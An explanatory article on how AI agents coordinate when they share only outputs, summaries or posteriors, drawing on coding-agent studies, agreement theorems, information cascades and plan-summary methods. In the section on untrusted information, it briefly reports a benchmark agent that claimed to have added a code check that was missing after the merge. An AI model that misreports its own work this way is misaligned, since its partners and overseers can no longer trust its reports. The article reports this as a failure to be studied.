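# Coordination among AI agents that share only outputs or summaries rather than internal reasoning

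## What agents can show one another and what stays hidden

AI agents that work together rarely have access to one another's computation. Each usually sees only the others' actions, answers and messages, and has to act on those. Distributed computing, the study of separate machines that exchange messages over a network, has dealt with this kind of coordination since the 1970s. Language models have made it an everyday problem for programmers too, because they now run several coding agents on one program at the same time, each with its own task.

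*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a small example. A service keeps prices in a database. Agent A speeds it up by adding a cache of prices the program has already looked up, and changes the existing update function so that each update deletes the cached copy. Agent B, starting from the same original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Neither agent sees the other's work until both have finished. Each change passes its tests, and the two merge without a conflict. But if the program reads a price of 100, sets it to 80 through B's function and reads it again, it gets the old 100 from the cache. A's change requires every write to a price to clear the cached copy, and B's function doesn't do this. Even someone reading A's finished code would have to infer this rule from one line that removes an entry from the cache.

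An agent's *internal state* is everything it has computed or stored that could affect what it does next. *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* (Halpern, 2018) uses a closely related idea, the local state, which includes all the information an agent has access to. A poker player's local state consists of his cards, the bets so far and whatever he knows about the other players' strategies. A language model's internal state consists of activations (the numbers each layer computes for each piece of text) and an attention memory of the text so far. An *output* is an action, answer or message that other agents can observe, and a *summary* is an output that an agent writes to stand in for something longer, such as a plan or a body of evidence. Both are *projections* of the internal state, meaning functions of it that drop part of its information. Two different states can have the same projection,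 and an observer who has only the projection cannot tell them apart.

### From actions to hidden states

One can order the channels between agents by how close they come to the internal state.

| Channel | What B would receive from A in the price example | What B would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | The finished code | A's reasons, dropped attempts and next step |
| Answers only | "Caching works, all tests pass" | The grounds for the answer |
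| Summaries | "Reads now use a cache; every write must clear the entry" | Whatever A left out, and often any sign that A left it out |
| Full reasoning traces | All the text A wrote while working, including options it rejected | The computation behind the text |
| Hidden states | A's activations or attention memory | Possibly a way to use them, if B runs on a different model |

Finished actions leave much of the agents' work hidden. *Before the Pull Request (2026)*, a study of coding agents that share a repository, notes that abandoned duplicate work never reaches the project's record, and that when two agents race to close the same task, only the winner leaves a trace.

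Moving down the table does not always help, however. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), coding agents took turns editing a program. All of them saw the current code, and some also saw the history of their partner's edits. Agents with the history overwrote their partner's work in 30% of hand-offs, compared with 15% for agents without it. Judging by the transcripts, agents with the history often compared their partner's edits with their own task, took them for mistakes and replaced them. Agents without the history sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it.

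A *reasoning trace*, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, is an output rather than a direct view of the model's computation. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of ways to connect language models, describes how information is lost when a model writes each token (a word or a piece of one). The model converts its internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The state also reflected the alternatives, their relative probabilities and the model's uncertainty, but the text contains only the chosen token. This loss can be measured in bits. A trace may also misreport what determined the answer, which is known as the problem of faithfulness.

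How much a trace loses depends on who reads it. A language model's activations follow from its weights and the text in front of it, which already includes the results of any random sampling. A second copy of the same model, given the same prompt and the whole trace, could therefore recompute very nearly the same state. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, make the general point that one can recover a processor's internal states from its history in deterministic systems without outside inputs or failures. An agent that runs on another model, or that lacks the prompt, cannot recompute the state this way and must interpret the text. Engineers can also pass activations or attention memory directly between models instead of text, but Liu notes that people cannot read that channel.

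### When a summary is enough

Dropping information does no harm if the receiver had no use for it. Suppose A's internal state is *x*, B's own information is *y*, and A sends the summary *s(x)*. B chooses an action, and its payoff *u* depends on that action and on the state of the world *w*. The summary is sufficient for B's decision if the best rule that uses only *s(x)* and *y* does as well, on average, as the best rule that uses *x* and *y*:

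$$\max_f \; E[u(f(s(x), y), w)] = \max_g \; E[u(g(x, y), w)]$$

The left side cannot exceed the right, since an agent that had *x* could compute *s(x)*. This holds for an ideal reasoner, but a real agent can lose track of details in a long trace and do better with the summary. The summary can discard nearly all of *x* and still pass. In the price example, one sentence about clearing the cache would have been enough for B, but not for an agent whose task was to limit the cache's memory use. A sender therefore has to know something about the receiver's decision before it can tell what to leave out.

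Xia and colleagues tested how much a short message about a code change helps an agent. The agent wrote code that called four helper functions while a scripted change gave some of them a new name, an extra required argument or a different type of result. They counted the tests that passed with either the agent's code or the scripted change alone but failed with both. The average was 2.50 failures without a message and 0.04 with a message of about 130 tokens describing the change. They then made similar changes to 12 real helper functions in Django, a widely used web framework. Without a message, the agent produced such failures in 105 of 108 runs, and the message prevented them in 89 of the 108.

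Xia and colleagues generated these messages from the finished change, so the messages were complete and accurate. They did not test agents halfway through their work, which would have to guess which parts of their unfinished code the partner will depend on. The failure rates also don't measure how common the problem is. In 834 runs on 417 pairs of real, reviewed Django changes, the researchers found it once, perhaps because the developers had already made those changes compatible.

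### Measuring success and sorting failures

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) defines coordination as the capability to act and communicate in accordance with others. One can measure it by comparing the agents' joint result with that of a single agent that holds all the information. That single agent represents what Halpern and Moses call distributed knowledge, which is what someone would know if they knew everything each member of the group knows. The comparison matters because agents also fail when they lack skill, and better coordination would not prevent those failures.

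Mediratta and colleagues ran this comparison on pairs of programming tasks that conflict in the same stretch of code, though a careful programmer can satisfy both. One agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and given both tasks succeeded on 62% of the pairs. Two such agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, succeeded on 16%. When the second agent started from the first one's finished edit, they succeeded on 54%. Seeing the finished edit therefore closed most of the gap, even though the agents exchanged no messages. Two agents can also outperform the single agent, since they get two attempts at the problem. With Qwen3.8 Flash Next, a smaller model running in the Codex coding tool, the pair taking turns solved 76% and the single agent 66%.

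A pair of agents may fall short of the yardstick because of *missing information*: the message lacked something the receiver needed. This happened in the bulk price update, and a better message would have fixed it.

*Unused information* reaches the receiver but doesn't affect what it does, so a better message doesn't help. Mediratta and colleagues gave their parallel agents a message channel. Most agents wrote to their partner before they began editing, but the recipients left about a third of the messages unread and read only 21–23% before making their own first edit. The success rate on the clashing tasks was 20%, only slightly above the 16% without a channel. Since 88% of the conversations on those tasks dealt with the contested code, the content of the messages was not the main problem. Khatua and colleagues describe a similar case in which both agents announced their plans clearly, but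 one then worked as if its partner's code would not exist.

With *untrusted information*, the receiver has no basis for trusting what it is told. One agent in *CooperBench* promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner had relied on the claim and could not verify it because it was working in a separate copy of the program. An agent that doubts a true report can do just as much damage. Khatua and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that training encourages such doubt because being cautious about claims it cannot check helps a model when a user may be misleading it, even though the same caution hurts when the model cannot see its partner's work.

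A manual review of 50 failed runs found that in 42%, one agent had made its work clear but the other acted as though it had not. Broken or uncheckable promises accounted for 32%, and failures to share information or answer questions for 26%. In this sample, more failures involved information a partner had shared than information it had not. These categories correspond only loosely to unused, untrusted and missing information, since a broken promise is primarily the sender's fault, and the models date from 2025.

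### Inference, convention and common knowledge

An agent that cannot see its partner's internal state can try to infer it. *Theory of mind* is the ability to infer another agent's beliefs, goals or next action from observation. A programmer uses it when she reads a colleague's past changes, guesses what he is trying to do and avoids interfering with his work.

Guessing gets harder when each side's best move depends on the other's guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) discusses a case from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which a couple lose each other in a department store and have not agreed where to meet. He cannot simply predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she predicts he will go. They find each other if some place is so obvious that each is sure it is obvious to both. A *convention* is a shared rule for choosing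 or reading actions, and it works because the others follow it too. With a convention, agents don't have to rely on there being an obvious choice. If A and B had both followed the rule that all price changes go through the existing update function, B's code would have cleared the cache without B knowing the cache existed.

Agents rely on shared conventions to communicate. A protocol sets out such conventions as formal rules for the format, order and meaning of messages. In *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) compare nine protocols, two of which let agents negotiate the message format while they run.

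It may not be enough for every agent to know such a rule. Suppose every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each thinks that she alone knows. If one student then says it aloud, it becomes *common knowledge*: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses write $E\varphi$ for "everyone knows $\varphi$" and $E^k\varphi$ for the same phrase repeated *k* times; $\varphi$ is common knowledge when $E^k\varphi$ holds for every *k*. A shared record can have the same effect as the announcement. If processors draw all their knowledge from one shared memory, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. Many tasks need only a level or two, as when B just had to know about the cache. But some joint actions need every level, which is hard to reach through private messages.

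Halpern and Moses use the coordinated attack problem to show that no finite exchange over a channel that may lose messages can create common knowledge of an attack. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose, so neither will attack unless he is certain that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn. Even if the proposal arrives, A does not know that it has, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B does not know whether that arrived, and each further delivery adds at most one level of knowledge. If no message is delivered, B has not heard of the plan and will not attack. Suppose *k* delivered messages are too few and *k* + 1 are enough. Whoever sends the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even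 if it did not. Then *k* messages were enough, which is a contradiction, so generals who insist on certainty never attack. They can attack if they accept a small risk that one of them will do so alone. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, analyse a method in which one side draws a random number and includes it in its messages, and each side attacks only if the level of knowledge it has counted reaches that number. Over *R* rounds of messages, the chance that one side attacks alone is at most 1/*R*, whichever messages the enemy stops, provided the enemy cannot read the number. They prove that no method can guarantee a lower risk in the worst case.

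## Two reasoners who announce only their conclusions

The two generals want the same thing and lack only assurance about each other. Agents can also have different evidence about a question of fact and tell each other only how likely they think a claim is to be true. An agent's *posterior* is the probability it gives to a claim after considering its evidence, so it is a summary in a single number. The standard for comparison is again what the agents know between them, their *pooled evidence*. Economists, and later computer scientists, have worked out how close agents can come to this standard by exchanging posteriors, assuming they reason perfectly.

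### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. The prior is the probability they gave to each possibility before they saw any evidence. The result holds even if they have since seen different evidence and neither knows what the other saw.

The proof represents an agent's evidence as a sorting of the possible states of the world into groups. The agent knows which group contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states within it. This sorting is the agent's *information partition*. Each agent knows the other's partition, meaning what the other would see in each state, but not which of the other's groups contains the true state.

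Now take the smallest set of states *C* that contains the true state and consists of whole groups for both agents. Anything that is common knowledge holds throughout *C*. So if it is common knowledge that the first agent's posterior for event *E* is $q_1$, the agent must have that posterior in each of its groups $P_j$ inside *C*:

$$p(E \cap P_j) = q_1 \, p(P_j) \quad \text{for every } j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p(E \cap C) = q_1 \, p(C)$$

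The same sum over the second agent's groups gives $p(E \cap C) = q_2 \, p(C)$. Both posteriors therefore equal the probability of *E* given *C*, so they equal each other.

The result fails if the agents merely know each other's posteriors. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, which one can picture as faults that might have caused a program crash. The agents are assessing the claim that the fault is in the database code, which is true of faults 1 and 4. Agent A has a log that separates faults 1 and 2 from faults 3 and 4. Agent B has a test result that separates fault 4 from the other three. The actual cause is fault 1, so A's posterior is 1/2 and B's is 1/3.

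A can work out B's posterior, because both faults that A considers possible would leave B at 1/3. B can work out A's, because A would be at 1/2 with either reading of the log. They still disagree. B cannot exclude fault 3, and if fault 3 were the cause, A would not know whether B's posterior was 1/3 or 1. B's posterior is therefore not common knowledge.

### Taking turns

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how two agents can move from private posteriors to a common one by taking turns announcing their current posteriors. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number and recomputes its own posterior. In the crash example, the exchange takes four steps.

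| Step | Announcement | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 1/2 | Nothing, since A would have announced 1/2 with either reading of its log |
| 2 | B: 1/3 | Fault 4, which would have put B at 1 |
| 3 | A: 1/2 | Fault 3. If the log had pointed to faults 3 and 4, A would now know it was 3 and would have announced 0 |
| 4 | B: 1/2 | Nothing further. The two agree |

A's log had already excluded fault 4, so A learned nothing about the crash from B's announcement in step 2. But after the announcement, both agents knew that A had excluded fault 4, so B could draw a new conclusion when A repeated its first number.

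If both partitions have finitely many groups, the exchange must end in agreement. Each informative announcement splits at least one of the listener's groups, and only finitely many splits are possible. Once neither agent's announcement would split any of the other's groups, both posteriors are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

Agreement can take a long time, though, with no visible progress. For any number *n*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case in which each agent repeats its own posterior, which conflicts with the other's, for *n* − 1 steps, and the two agree at step *n*. The later paper *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that any finite sequence of announcements could begin an exchange between perfect reasoners, unless one agent announces 0 or 1 and the other fails to agree immediately.

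In one of their examples, the two agents take turns announcing 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. The first announcement rules out nothing, but each later 1/4 rules out some states in which the speaker would have been certain, until one agent has ruled out enough to move to 3/4. An engineer who ended the exchange as soon as both agents gave the same number would have stopped at 1/4, although the pooled evidence supports 3/4. Matching answers are therefore a poor signal that agents have nothing left to learn from each other.

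### Agreement without the pooled evidence

Even after two agents finish exchanging conclusions, they can be far from knowing what their combined information implies. Suppose A and B each toss a fair coin, see only their own, and announce the probability that the two coins landed on different faces. Whichever face A sees, that probability is 1/2, so A announces 1/2, and B does the same. Neither learns anything about the other's coin, because each would have announced 1/2 with either face. They agree at once, and their agreement is common knowledge, but repeating the announcements would teach them nothing more. If either had announced the face of its coin, the other would have known whether the coins differed.

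*Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, an essay on the 1982 paper, makes the same point with dice. Two people each roll a fair die and estimate the probability that the results match. Both estimates stay at 1/6, even if both people rolled a six.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis argue that such cases are rare. In their analysis, a single step of the exchange takes the agents, with probability 1, to the posterior that pooled evidence would have given them, because different evidence nearly always leads to at least slightly different numbers. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, A announces 49% after heads and 51% after tails, so B can tell from the number how A's coin landed.

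How reassuring this is depends on how precisely agents report. If the coins land heads 50.01% of the time, B has to notice the difference between 49.99% and 50.01% and treat it as meaningful. If agents round to whole percentages, or write that the chances are about even, their reports reveal no more than they would with fair coins. Language models usually give rounded numbers or words, so the case that is exceptional in theory may be fairly ordinary for them.

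How the pieces of evidence relate to each other also matters. Two pieces are informational substitutes if, roughly, each is worth less to someone who already has the other. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents a result by Frongillo and colleagues that when agents with such evidence nearly agree, they are also close to the estimate they would have reached by pooling it. The coins are complements, because each is worthless alone and the two together are decisive. Questions about whether two things fit together often have this structure. In the price example, someone had to combine a fact about A's cache with a fact about B's function to see that the program would return the old price.

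A posterior also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Aumann considers two people who estimate the chance that a coin of unknown bias will land heads on the next toss, and who initially consider every bias equally likely. Someone who has seen one toss land heads should estimate 2/3, and so should someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. If the two people know that each has seen one toss, and they announce 2/3 and 1/3, both can infer that there was one head and one tail and move to 1/2. If they don't know how many tosses the other has seen, they may still disagree after the first exchange, and they must use their prior for the number of tosses to work out what the announcements imply.

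A posterior also doesn't show whether the speaker and listener have the same evidence. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever* describes a coin that lands on one side nine times out of ten and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the tosses, picked at random, and both see heads, so each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. Their pooled evidence supports 99% if they saw different tosses, but only 90% if they saw the same one. When Abigail announces 90%, Benjamin has to allow for both possibilities, so he moves to about 94%.

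He can do this only because he knows the chance that they saw the same toss. Language models have no comparable figure for how much of their training data they share. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) combines the posteriors of several models with a formula that assumes their private evidence is independent, given the truth. The paper acknowledges that models' training data and tools typically overlap and that the formula then produces overconfident estimates.

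### How long agreement takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) proves that the exchanges Aumann's theorem calls for need not be extremely long. Two agents with a common prior estimate a quantity between 0 and 1. Exchanging on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages is enough to bring their estimates within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1 - \delta$, however much evidence they hold. They can send two-bit messages instead of exact posteriors, and the number of messages stays of the same order. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, this is on the order of a thousand messages.

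The bound follows from what an agent should expect after it makes an announcement. In Aaronson's illustration, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice answers that she puts it at 90%. Her 90% already takes his 5% into account, so she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. It may be a little higher or lower depending on what else he knows, but she has no reason to expect him to move only partway toward her estimate.

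Write *a* for the estimate Alice announces and *b* for Bob's next one. Since *b* averages out to *a* whatever Alice has announced, the averages over the prior satisfy

$$E[b^2] = E[a^2] + E[(b-a)^2]$$

As long as the two estimates differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, the last term is at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The same holds when Bob announces *b* and Alice revises, so every message raises the average square by at least that amount. The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average square cannot exceed 1, and this much disagreement can last at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages.

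This argument doesn't depend on the amount of evidence because the agents only have to agree with each other. They might have to exchange nearly as many bits as their combined evidence contains to approximate an arbitrary function of it. Aaronson explicitly sets aside whether the shared estimate is accurate, and the agents with the fair coins meet his criterion for agreement before they send anything.

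### Agents who see only earlier choices

Agents can reach approximate agreement even if they announce only which action they would take. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives a bound on the order of $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds for this kind of exchange. But the bound applies only if the agents keep responding to each other. Often each agent acts once and sees only what earlier agents chose, as when reviewers take turns approving or rejecting a change and each can see the earlier verdicts.

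Banerjee, in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), showed that such a sequence can stop accumulating evidence after a few agents. In a simple version, one of two options is right, and each is equally likely to be. Each agent receives an independent private signal that points to the right option two times in three. The agents choose in turn, and an indifferent agent follows its own signal.

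The first agent follows its signal, so the second can infer what that signal was. If the second agent's signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel out, leaving the second agent indifferent, and it follows its own signal. So the first two choices reveal the first two signals. If those choices differ, the third agent is in the same position as the first.

If both chose option X, however, the third agent has two signals for X and at most one against it. It chooses X whatever its own signal is, so its choice reveals nothing about that signal. The fourth agent and all later ones are then in the same position. This is an *information cascade*, in which each new agent has fresh evidence that never reaches the others.

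For any pair of agents at the start, the chance is 4/9 that both signals are right, 1/9 that both are wrong and 4/9 that they cancel and the process begins again. Among the herds that form, the wrong ones therefore make up

$$\frac{1/9}{4/9 + 1/9} = \frac{1}{5}$$

On average, a herd forms after only 3.6 agents have chosen. If indifferent agents toss a coin instead of following their own signal, the share of wrong herds rises to two in seven, because the second agent's choice then reveals less.

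A group that shared its signals and followed the majority would be wrong 21% of the time with five agents, 12% with 11, and less than 0.1% with 101. The herd remains wrong 20% of the time however many agents join it, even though none of them has reasoned badly. An onlooker who understood the process would give the popular option a probability of 4/5 after two matching choices and still 4/5 after a hundred, whereas someone who treated every choice as separate evidence would by then be almost certain.

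The problem comes from sharing only choices. After two choices of X, a third agent has a posterior of 8/9 for X if its own signal favours X and 2/3 if its signal favours Y, so it chooses X either way. If the agents announced their posteriors instead, the next agent could recover every signal, and the group would do as well as with pooled evidence. In the terms used for failed coordination, this is a case of missing information, which a slightly richer message would supply.

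Bikhchandani and colleagues also stress that herds are fragile, because so little evidence supports them. Suppose a later agent receives a signal favouring Y, and everyone knows that this agent's signal is right nine times in ten. The earlier choices give odds of 4 to 1 for X and the new signal gives 9 to 1 for Y, so the agent chooses Y. The agents after it see this choice and learn from it.

### Relaying a report

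In many systems of language models, some agents read the evidence and others decide based on their reports. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) models this kind of delegated decision. Each specialist reads a record that the coordinator has not seen and sends one of a limited number of possible reports. The coordinator must then name a complete plan that works or correctly conclude that none exists. It may look at the records before deciding, but incurs a penalty for doing so. In this model, all reports are accurate.

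Let *Z* be everything the coordinator has at hand when it decides. The lowest error rate that any decision rule can achieve with *Z* is

$$V(Z) = E\left[\,1 - \max_a P(a \text{ is correct} \mid Z)\,\right]$$

An actual planner has an error rate of $V(Z) + e(Z)$, where $e(Z)$ is the additional error from using $Z$ badly. Further calculation can reduce $e(Z)$, but to reduce $V(Z)$ the coordinator needs new information from the records or different reports from the specialists.

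An agent's analysis of *Z* is a summary of *Z*, and a perfect reasoner can do no better with a summary than with the original. So when a chain of perfect reasoners relays a report, the last can do no better than the first could have done, unless one of them consults new information.

Error rates measure the loss for one particular decision. To measure it for an agent that reports probabilities, one can use the log loss, which charges the agent $-\log_2 r$ bits if it gave probability *r* to what turned out to be true. Let *Y* be the answer to the question, *X* the pooled evidence and *M* the messages, which the agents compute from *X*. The lowest average loss with *M* is the entropy $H(Y \mid M)$, the uncertainty about *Y* that remains once one knows *M*. With the pooled evidence it is $H(Y \mid X)$. The messages therefore cost

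$$H(Y \mid M) - H(Y \mid X) = I(Y; X \mid M)$$

The right-hand side is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much someone who had read the messages could still learn about the answer from the pooled evidence. It is zero exactly when the messages give the same posterior as the pooled evidence.

For the two fair coins, the loss is one bit, the largest possible on a yes-or-no question. After both agents announce 1/2, the answer is still as uncertain as a coin toss, but their pooled evidence would settle it. In the crash example, A and B also end up at 1/2, but the loss is zero because their pooled evidence wouldn't have settled the question. In a long line of agents that has formed a herd, the loss approaches 0.72 bits, the uncertainty of someone who is 80% sure.

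A specialist can't keep this loss low just by reporting accurately on its own record. In one of Ao and colleagues' cases, two providers must offer the same appointment slot. Suppose the slots are numbered 00 to 99, each provider has one free slot, and each specialist can report one digit of its provider's slot. If both report the first digit and the digits match, ten slots could still suit both providers, and the coordinator may need ten checks to be sure of the right answer. If one reports the first digit and the other reports the second, only one slot remains possible, and two checks are enough. Each specialist sends the same amount of information about its own record either way, but the second arrangement works better because the reports complement each other. The specialists have to agree in advance who reports which digit.

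Ao and colleagues also tested language models on eight service assignments in which some appointments needed outside providers. One model proposed a plan from the specialists' reports and was right in five of the eight. A second model reviewed the plan using the same reports and was also right in five. A third reviewed it and was allowed to open the original records. It opened 2.25 records on average and was right in all eight.

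The researchers then calculated the best decision that the reports allowed in each case. The first two models had made that decision every time, so the reviewer without access to the records had nothing left to correct, although even the best decision would be expected to fail about 45% of the time. Eight cases are too few to estimate how much access to the records helps in general. The models also received the relevant probabilities, which made the reports easier to use well. The test illustrates the limit $V(Z)$ for models that have already reached it, but it does not show how often models reach it in ordinary work.

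### Where real models depart from the theory

Unlike a perfect reasoner, real models have not already drawn every conclusion that their evidence supports, so for them $e(Z)$ is often above zero and relaying can help. For example, an agent that is asked whether 8,051 is prime has all the evidence in the number itself, so the conditional mutual information between the answer and any hint, given the number, is zero. Yet the message "83 × 97" saves an agent that hasn't found the factors from having to search for them. A second agent that reviews a plan, finds a mistake in the arithmetic and passes on the correction helps in the same way.

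Exchanges of posteriors are hard to compute. To interpret a number, the listener has to work out what the speaker would have announced in every possible state, given everything either of them has announced so far. Aaronson describes a procedure by which agents with limited computing power can imitate perfect reasoners, but its running time grows exponentially in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $1/\varepsilon^6$ alone is a million, and he calls the procedure impractical. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever* concludes that people who try to follow the method will soon be unable to say what a partner's new number implies, and will do better to share their observations and analysis. The same is probably true of language models. When one of them changes its answer after seeing another's, that is little evidence that it made this kind of inference, since it may have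 just deferred.

The agents also need to know a lot about each other before they start. As Aaronson notes, messages are useless to agents that don't know each other's partitions, because neither can tell what an announcement excludes. A common prior may not be enough. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the usual argument for common priors supports only the claim that rational agents update on the same prior, not that they know what it is. Two copies of one model with the same instructions probably come closest to meeting these conditions. Models from different developers have no obvious way to find out how their priors differ.

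Aumann suspected that people who respect each other's intelligence may still disagree because each suspects the other of systematic bias. A listener with that suspicion has no firm basis for revising its estimate, and it cannot check a posterior announced without its reasoning. By contrast, a listener who receives the factors of 8,051 can check them by multiplying, without trusting the sender.

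## Planning agents that exchange summaries of their plans

Perfect reasoners who exchange posteriors only have to agree on what is true, but agents that act in the same place also have to make their plans compatible. A plan also contains much more information than a single probability. Researchers in distributed AI, the study of groups of problem-solving programs, worked on what one planner should tell another long before language models existed. Their programs stored plans in an explicit symbolic form, so the researchers could determine exactly what a summary left out and whether the omission was safe.

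### Sharing outlines

*Using Partial Global Plans to Coordinate Distributed Problem Solvers* (Durfee and Lesser, 1987) describes a method for coordinating agents whose communication channels are slow and have limited capacity. In a typical task, vehicle tracking, each agent receives signals from the sensors in one area, and together the agents have to map the paths of vehicles that cross several areas. Sending all the raw data to one site might take far more communication than exchanging selected results.

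In partial global planning, each agent instead sends the others an outline of its local plan, without the detailed actions: its goal, the order of its main steps and roughly how long each will take. If the outlines suggest that two agents are tracking the same vehicle, an agent that receives them can combine them into a *partial global plan*, which covers the joint work of some of the agents. It can then rearrange its own steps, for instance by leaving an overlapping area to its partner, or by starting with the data from the border because its partner needs to know where the vehicle crossed.

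The agents can start before approving a common plan. Durfee and Lesser accept that outlines may be incomplete, out of date or inconsistent with each other. The agents agree on a plan when they can, and otherwise each acts on its own version. This works well when a mismatch leads only to duplicated or late work. It is riskier when two agents can physically collide or ruin each other's results, because the outline may omit the step that causes the damage.

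In *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination*, Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007) summarize a plan by listing every condition that any version of it could need or change. The summary leaves out which choices bring about which conditions, and exactly when.

### Conditions that must or may hold

Clement and colleagues represent a plan as a tree, with the whole task at the top and the actions that the agent can carry out directly as the leaves. At some points in the tree the agent has to carry out all the branches, and at others it picks one. A *refinement* is one way of filling in the details of the plan. Each leaf lists the conditions that its action needs beforehand, those that hold while it runs and those that it leaves behind.

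The main example is a factory with three planning agents. The production manager has to make a part called G from parts A and B, on either of two machines, M1 and M2, and then turn G into a part called H, which only M2 can do. The facilities manager has to service both machines, in either order, and the inventory manager has to move some other parts. All three need the same two transports.

A summary lists the conditions before, during and after the whole plan. The conditions before it are those that something outside the plan has to supply. They don't include part G, because the production manager makes G itself. Each condition is labeled *must* if it holds in every refinement of the plan and *may* if it holds only in some. A second label gives the timing: at the very start, at the very end, throughout or at some point. In the production manager's summary, "part A is available" is a *must*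 condition at the start. "M1 is available" is a *may* condition at some point, since the manager could make G on M2 instead.

A program computes these summaries from the leaves upward. All the conditions of a leaf are *must* conditions. If the branches are alternatives, a condition stays *must* only if it is *must* in every branch. If the agent carries out all the branches, the program drops a need that an earlier branch is certain to satisfy, and generally changes it to *may* if an earlier branch might satisfy it. A condition keeps the label "at the very start" only if it applies from the moment the larger plan begins.

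At each step the program looks only at the summaries one level down, which reduces computation but loses some information. For example, the production manager can't make H without M2, yet its summary lists "M2 is available" only as a *may* precondition. The summary for making G shows that this step may need M2 to be free and may leave M2 free afterwards, but not that the two go together. The program therefore allows for the possibility that making G frees M2 for the next step without having needed it. Errors of this kind may make a coordinator keep searching for a schedule that doesn't exist, but they won't make it approve one that fails.

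### Two tests of compatibility

Clement and colleagues apply two tests to the agents' summaries and any agreed order for their work. The plans pass *CanAnyWay* if they will succeed however the agents fill in the details, and they pass *MightSomeWay* if they might succeed in at least one way. Since many different plans can have the same summary, CanAnyWay requires that every set of plans with those summaries would succeed.

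Suppose two agents share one machine, M. Agent A is making a frame. It cuts metal on M for two hours and then assembles the frame by hand for three. Agent B is finishing some panels. It cleans them for two hours, without M, and then polishes them, either on M for one hour or by hand for three. M is free at the beginning. The summaries of the two plans contain these conditions for M:

| | A's summary | B's summary |
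|---|---|---|
| Before | M is free (must, at the start) | M is free (may, at some point) |
| During | M is busy (must, at some point) | M is busy (may, at some point) |
| After | M is free again (must) | M is free again (may) |

If A finishes its plan before B starts, the summaries prove that the plans are safe. A finds M free and leaves it free, so B can use it. CanAnyWay holds, and B doesn't have to reveal how it will polish the panels, or even decide how. But the work then takes eight to ten hours.

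Now suppose both agents want to start at once. A is certain to use M and B may use it, but the summaries don't show whether their use would overlap, so CanAnyWay fails. MightSomeWay holds because nothing in the summaries makes a clash unavoidable, so it is worth exchanging summaries of the steps one level down. These show that A needs M only for cutting and that polishing is the only step for which B might need it. If A finishes cutting before B starts polishing, CanAnyWay holds again. The agents then finish in five hours, and B can still choose either way of polishing.

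If each agent had to occupy M throughout its plan, MightSomeWay would fail for any schedule with overlapping plans. A coordinator could reject all of those schedules without asking for more detail.

The same tests work for quantities. In another of the paper's examples, a Mars rover can take several routes between two points, and its peak power use is between 4 and 6 watts depending on the route. With 3 watts available, it can't make the trip. With 4 watts, it can make the trip if it picks the right route and timing, and with 6 watts it can take any route.

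For conditions such as "M is free", Clement and colleagues compute CanAnyWay exactly but use a shortcut for MightSomeWay. An exact answer could require searching exponentially many schedules, so the program looks only for individual conflicts that are certain to happen. It is always right when it reports that plans can't work, but it sometimes reports that plans might work when they can't. Suppose one job leaves a machine switched off, and two later jobs each need it on and leave it on. Whichever runs first will fail, but either could run first, so the program finds no certain conflict and reports that the plans might work.

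The coordination procedure starts from the summaries of the agents' whole tasks. If CanAnyWay holds, it records a solution. If MightSomeWay fails, it abandons that line of search. Otherwise it gets more detail from an agent, rules out one of an agent's options, or adds a constraint on the order of two steps, and then tests again. After finding a solution, it can keep searching for a faster one.

### What early agreement saves and costs

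In the factory, the procedure found a solution from the top-level summaries almost immediately. In that solution, the three managers took turns, which kept each one's choices open but meant that only one worked at a time. Coordinating in more detail let their work overlap.

| Level of detail | Computing time | Time to complete all three plans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 1.9 seconds | 210 units |
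| Intermediate | 69 seconds | 180 units |
| More detailed | 667 seconds | 170 units |

The intermediate solution cut the completion time by 14% but used about 36 times as much computing. The most detailed one cut it by 19% but used about 350 times as much. How much detail is worth exchanging therefore depends on what an hour of factory time costs compared with an hour of computing.

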